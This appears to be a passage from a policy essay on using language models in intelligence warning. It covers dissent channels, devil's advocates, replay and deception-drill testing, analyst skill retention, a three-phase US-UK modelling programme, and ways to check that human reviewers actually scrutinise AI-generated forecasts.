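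The service needs to save the language model's answer and version along with each prompt, because the model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. A link shows that a report exists, but someone has to read the report to check that it supports the claim. Since nobody has time to check every link, analysts can limit full reading to the reports whose removal would move the program's estimate across a threshold.

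A complete log would be very valuable to a foreign spy. It could also make analysts timid if they feared that an inquiry would bring up their wild ideas years later. Restricting access to the rejected hypotheses would reduce both dangers.

### A route to the top for junior analysts

American analysts can complain formally under ODNI's Directive 203, but they normally have to use their own agency's procedures first. If those fail, or would not keep the complaint confidential, analysts can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who can advise, arbitrate or start an inquiry. This may protect an analyst whose superior distorts a judgement for political reasons, but it would probably be too slow for one who expects an attack within days.

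A faster route for warnings would have to overcome resistance from superiors, as the Israeli failure of 2023 shows. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, a superior threatened one of the border lookouts with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about an attack. The article blames officers' lack of respect for women and junior staff, and recommends something like the State Department's dissent channel, which lets ordinary staff send contrary views to senior leaders without fear of retaliation.

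For warning, an analyst could use such a channel to send a single page with a probability and a date, and the head of the service would have to reply within a day. Removing the writer's name, sex and rank for the first reading would make it harder to dismiss the page because of who wrote it. If each of 500 analysts could use the channel once a year, fewer than ten pages would arrive in an average week. A language model could group pages on the same subject.

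Most of the warnings would be wrong because attacks are rare. The channel would guarantee that a leader reads a warning, but he could still reject it.

### Devil's advocates

After 1973, on the Agranat Commission's recommendation, Israel's military tried another remedy, a devil's advocate unit to argue against accepted views. The Cipher Brief reports that by 2023 only a handful of people worked there. The unit's chief still wrote two assessments that September warning that Hamas's outlook had changed and that the group would soon attack, but senior officials ignored both.

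They may have ignored the unit's assessments partly because disagreeing was its job. Suppose 5 per cent of reassuring assessments are wrong. If a unit objects to all of them, its objections carry no information, because the chance that any one assessment is wrong stays at 5 per cent. If it objects to 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and only 10 per cent of the sound ones, an assessment it objects to has a 24 per cent chance of being wrong. A devil's advocate should therefore choose its cases, agree publicly when it finds nothing wrong, and let the service measure how often it is right.

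The Cipher Brief article recommends training every analyst to argue the other side rather than relying on a few designated contrarians. This spreads the skill, but an analyst arguing against her own department has less protection than one in a separate unit. Using a language model to argue the other side would be cheap, and Pfaff recommends using several models together with human judgement to keep analysts from all reaching the same conclusion. But a model that will argue against any assessment on request has the same weakness as the unit that always objects. It would be more useful to ask the model which observable events would distinguish an exercise from an attack, and then look for them.

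### Replaying past crises

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose testing a model on crises such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving it only the information analysts had at the time. Testers could compare its results with those of an analyst who uses structured methods. They could also include crises that did not lead to war.

Language models are hard to test on famous crises because their training data includes how those crises ended. Three kinds of material partly avoid this problem: crises that began after the model's training ended, secret episodes that nobody has published, and old crises with the names and places changed, though a model may still recognise a disguised Pearl Harbor. A service can make future tests much easier by saving a dated copy of its incoming reports every week, before anyone knows which ones matter.

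Replays will give a more precise estimate of how often a program raises false alarms than of how often it misses attacks. If a program detects nine of ten past attacks, its true detection rate could be from about 55 per cent to almost 100. If it raises 20 alarms in 1,000 quiet weeks, its true false-alarm rate is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. A good result on ten famous attacks is therefore not enough reason to assume that no attack is coming when the program raises no alarm.

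### Practising against a deceiver

Unlike a replay, in which the enemy's moves are already fixed, a deception drill has some of the service's own staff play the enemy and change their methods when a trick fails. They might send four invented divisions to the frontier every September, or plant a false report through three sources, while other staff and a copy of the program try to work out what is happening. The service can then count how many peaceful exercises it takes to push the estimate below the threshold for mobilising, which was three in the earlier calculation.

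Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, make a similar case for training officers. They argue that scripted exercises can teach officers to recognise the scenario instead of responding to an intelligent opponent. They suggest AI could supply adaptive opponents more cheaply, since realistic ones need experienced staff and a lot of preparation. Their proposal concerns decisions in the field, so its benefits for warning analysts are an inference.

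Drills need their own rules. ODNI's Directive 505 lets staff use malicious techniques against an agency's AI only if the agency's chief AI officer approves. Running the drill on a separate copy of the system keeps the invented divisions out of the real records. The results need strict protection because they show which deceptions work. The players may also have the same view of the enemy as the rest of their service, as Israel's red teams largely did in September 2023.

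### Keeping skills that the software replaces

Junior analysts traditionally learned what normal looks like by reading thousands of dull reports. Once software does that reading, they may reach senior posts without having seen routine activity for themselves. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, adds that working with generative AI can reduce the time juniors spend learning from mentors how to think about a problem, and that analysts short of time may accept its text uncritically. These arguments don't rest on measurements of lost skill, but the mechanism is plausible.

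A service needs to keep the skills that let analysts catch the software's mistakes and carry on when it stops working. It can let some other skills go. If software transcribes better than people, for example, few analysts need to type out recordings. The danger of the software becoming unavailable is serious enough that the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system their people depend on.

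One way to keep these skills is to have juniors sort raw reports by hand one day a fortnight, with a senior analyst beside them. For 100 juniors, this takes the equivalent of ten full-time posts. At two minutes an item, they would read 24,000 items that day. Many of these could be reports the filter had discarded, with test items planted among them, so that the reading trains the juniors and checks both their judgement and the filter's performance.

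American analysts must receive yearly training in the standards of Directive 203. Trump's memorandum called for a curriculum on AI for national security within 120 days, to teach staff how to use AI systems and what their limits are. Neither requirement includes practice without the software. An annual test with the software switched off would show whether new analysts are falling behind those who trained before it came into use.

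### The three-phase programme from SCSP and CETaS

Many of these safeguards need records that intelligence services do not yet keep. The programme that Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in April 2025 starts there. The United States and Britain would build it together:

| Phase | Work | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and label data on past and current conflicts | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
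| 2 | Build many separate models to assist analysts | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3 | Combine them in one simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These rough figures come from estimates for new American military space organisations, and the computing power for the last phase could cost far more.

Phase 1 would record the conditions in a country, how they change, which events lead to violence and which don't, and what leaders believe and how they reason. In Phase 2, companies might build models of whole regions from public data, while governments built smaller models of particular groups or people from secret data. Each model would come with a description of its assumptions and limits. Analysts would compare the results and treat each as one piece of evidence. In Phase 3, the simulation would run thousands of times on real and synthetic data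 to find different ways a war could start.

Phase 2 does the most to protect human judgement, because analysts can see the models disagree. But under the proposal, models at this stage need only be "thought-provoking", not accurate. That standard is enough for a model that suggests ideas, but a service that uses a model's number to decide whether to recall reservists needs to know how often such numbers have been right.

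Phase 3 is much more doubtful. It depends on better AI agents, which have since arrived, and on a "standard model" that would let researchers explain conflict as confidently as physicists explain atoms. Finding such a model would be a major scientific discovery. A single simulation would be harder to trace, as the report acknowledges, and would give one answer where separate models might disagree. The proposal is based on interviews and a review of research rather than trials, so a government could reasonably pay for Phase 1, test Phase 2 on replays and postpone the decision on Phase 3.

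### Can a busy officer really check the machine?

Critics of human oversight object that an officer with too many alerts will approve whatever the program recommends. Directive 505 lets staff reject an AI finding, but that is little use to someone with 40 seconds to read it. The objection is decisive for some tactical warnings. If an alert about a missile has to arrive within five seconds, people can set the rules beforehand and review the result afterwards, but they cannot examine the alert before it goes out.

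Strategic warning usually leaves analysts days or longer. They run short of time mainly because they have too many items to review, and a service can control that number. Six analysts who review all 200 daily forecasts have about 14 minutes for each one. If they review only the ten that lie close to a threshold, they have nearly five hours for each.

A service also has to find out whether the reviewers are really checking. The approval rate does not show this. A reviewer who approves 98 per cent of a program's drafts may be careful and have a very good program, or may not be reading them. Planting 20 drafts with serious errors would separate the two, since a careful reviewer might catch 16 and a careless one hardly any. Other measures help to explain the result:

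| Measure | Sign of a formality | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Few, or far fewer in busy weeks | The errors may be unrealistic |
| Change from the analyst's first estimate to the final one | Final estimates nearly always match the program's | The program may be right |
| Time spent on each draft | Reviewers approve long drafts within a minute | Easy to fake |
| Sources opened | Reviewers approve claims without opening the reports | Opening a report is not reading it |
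| Accuracy of rejections | Rejected findings prove right as often as accepted ones | Results take a long time to accumulate |

The service should take these measurements during night shifts and crisis drills as well as on quiet afternoons, because time pressure is most harmful when an attack may be close.

If reviewers catch hardly any planted errors, the service should give them fewer drafts and test them again. If they still miss most of the errors, the service should drop the check and tell its leaders that the warnings come straight from the program. Leaders will trust a warning or an all-clear too much if they believe an officer examined it when the officer only clicked to approve it.
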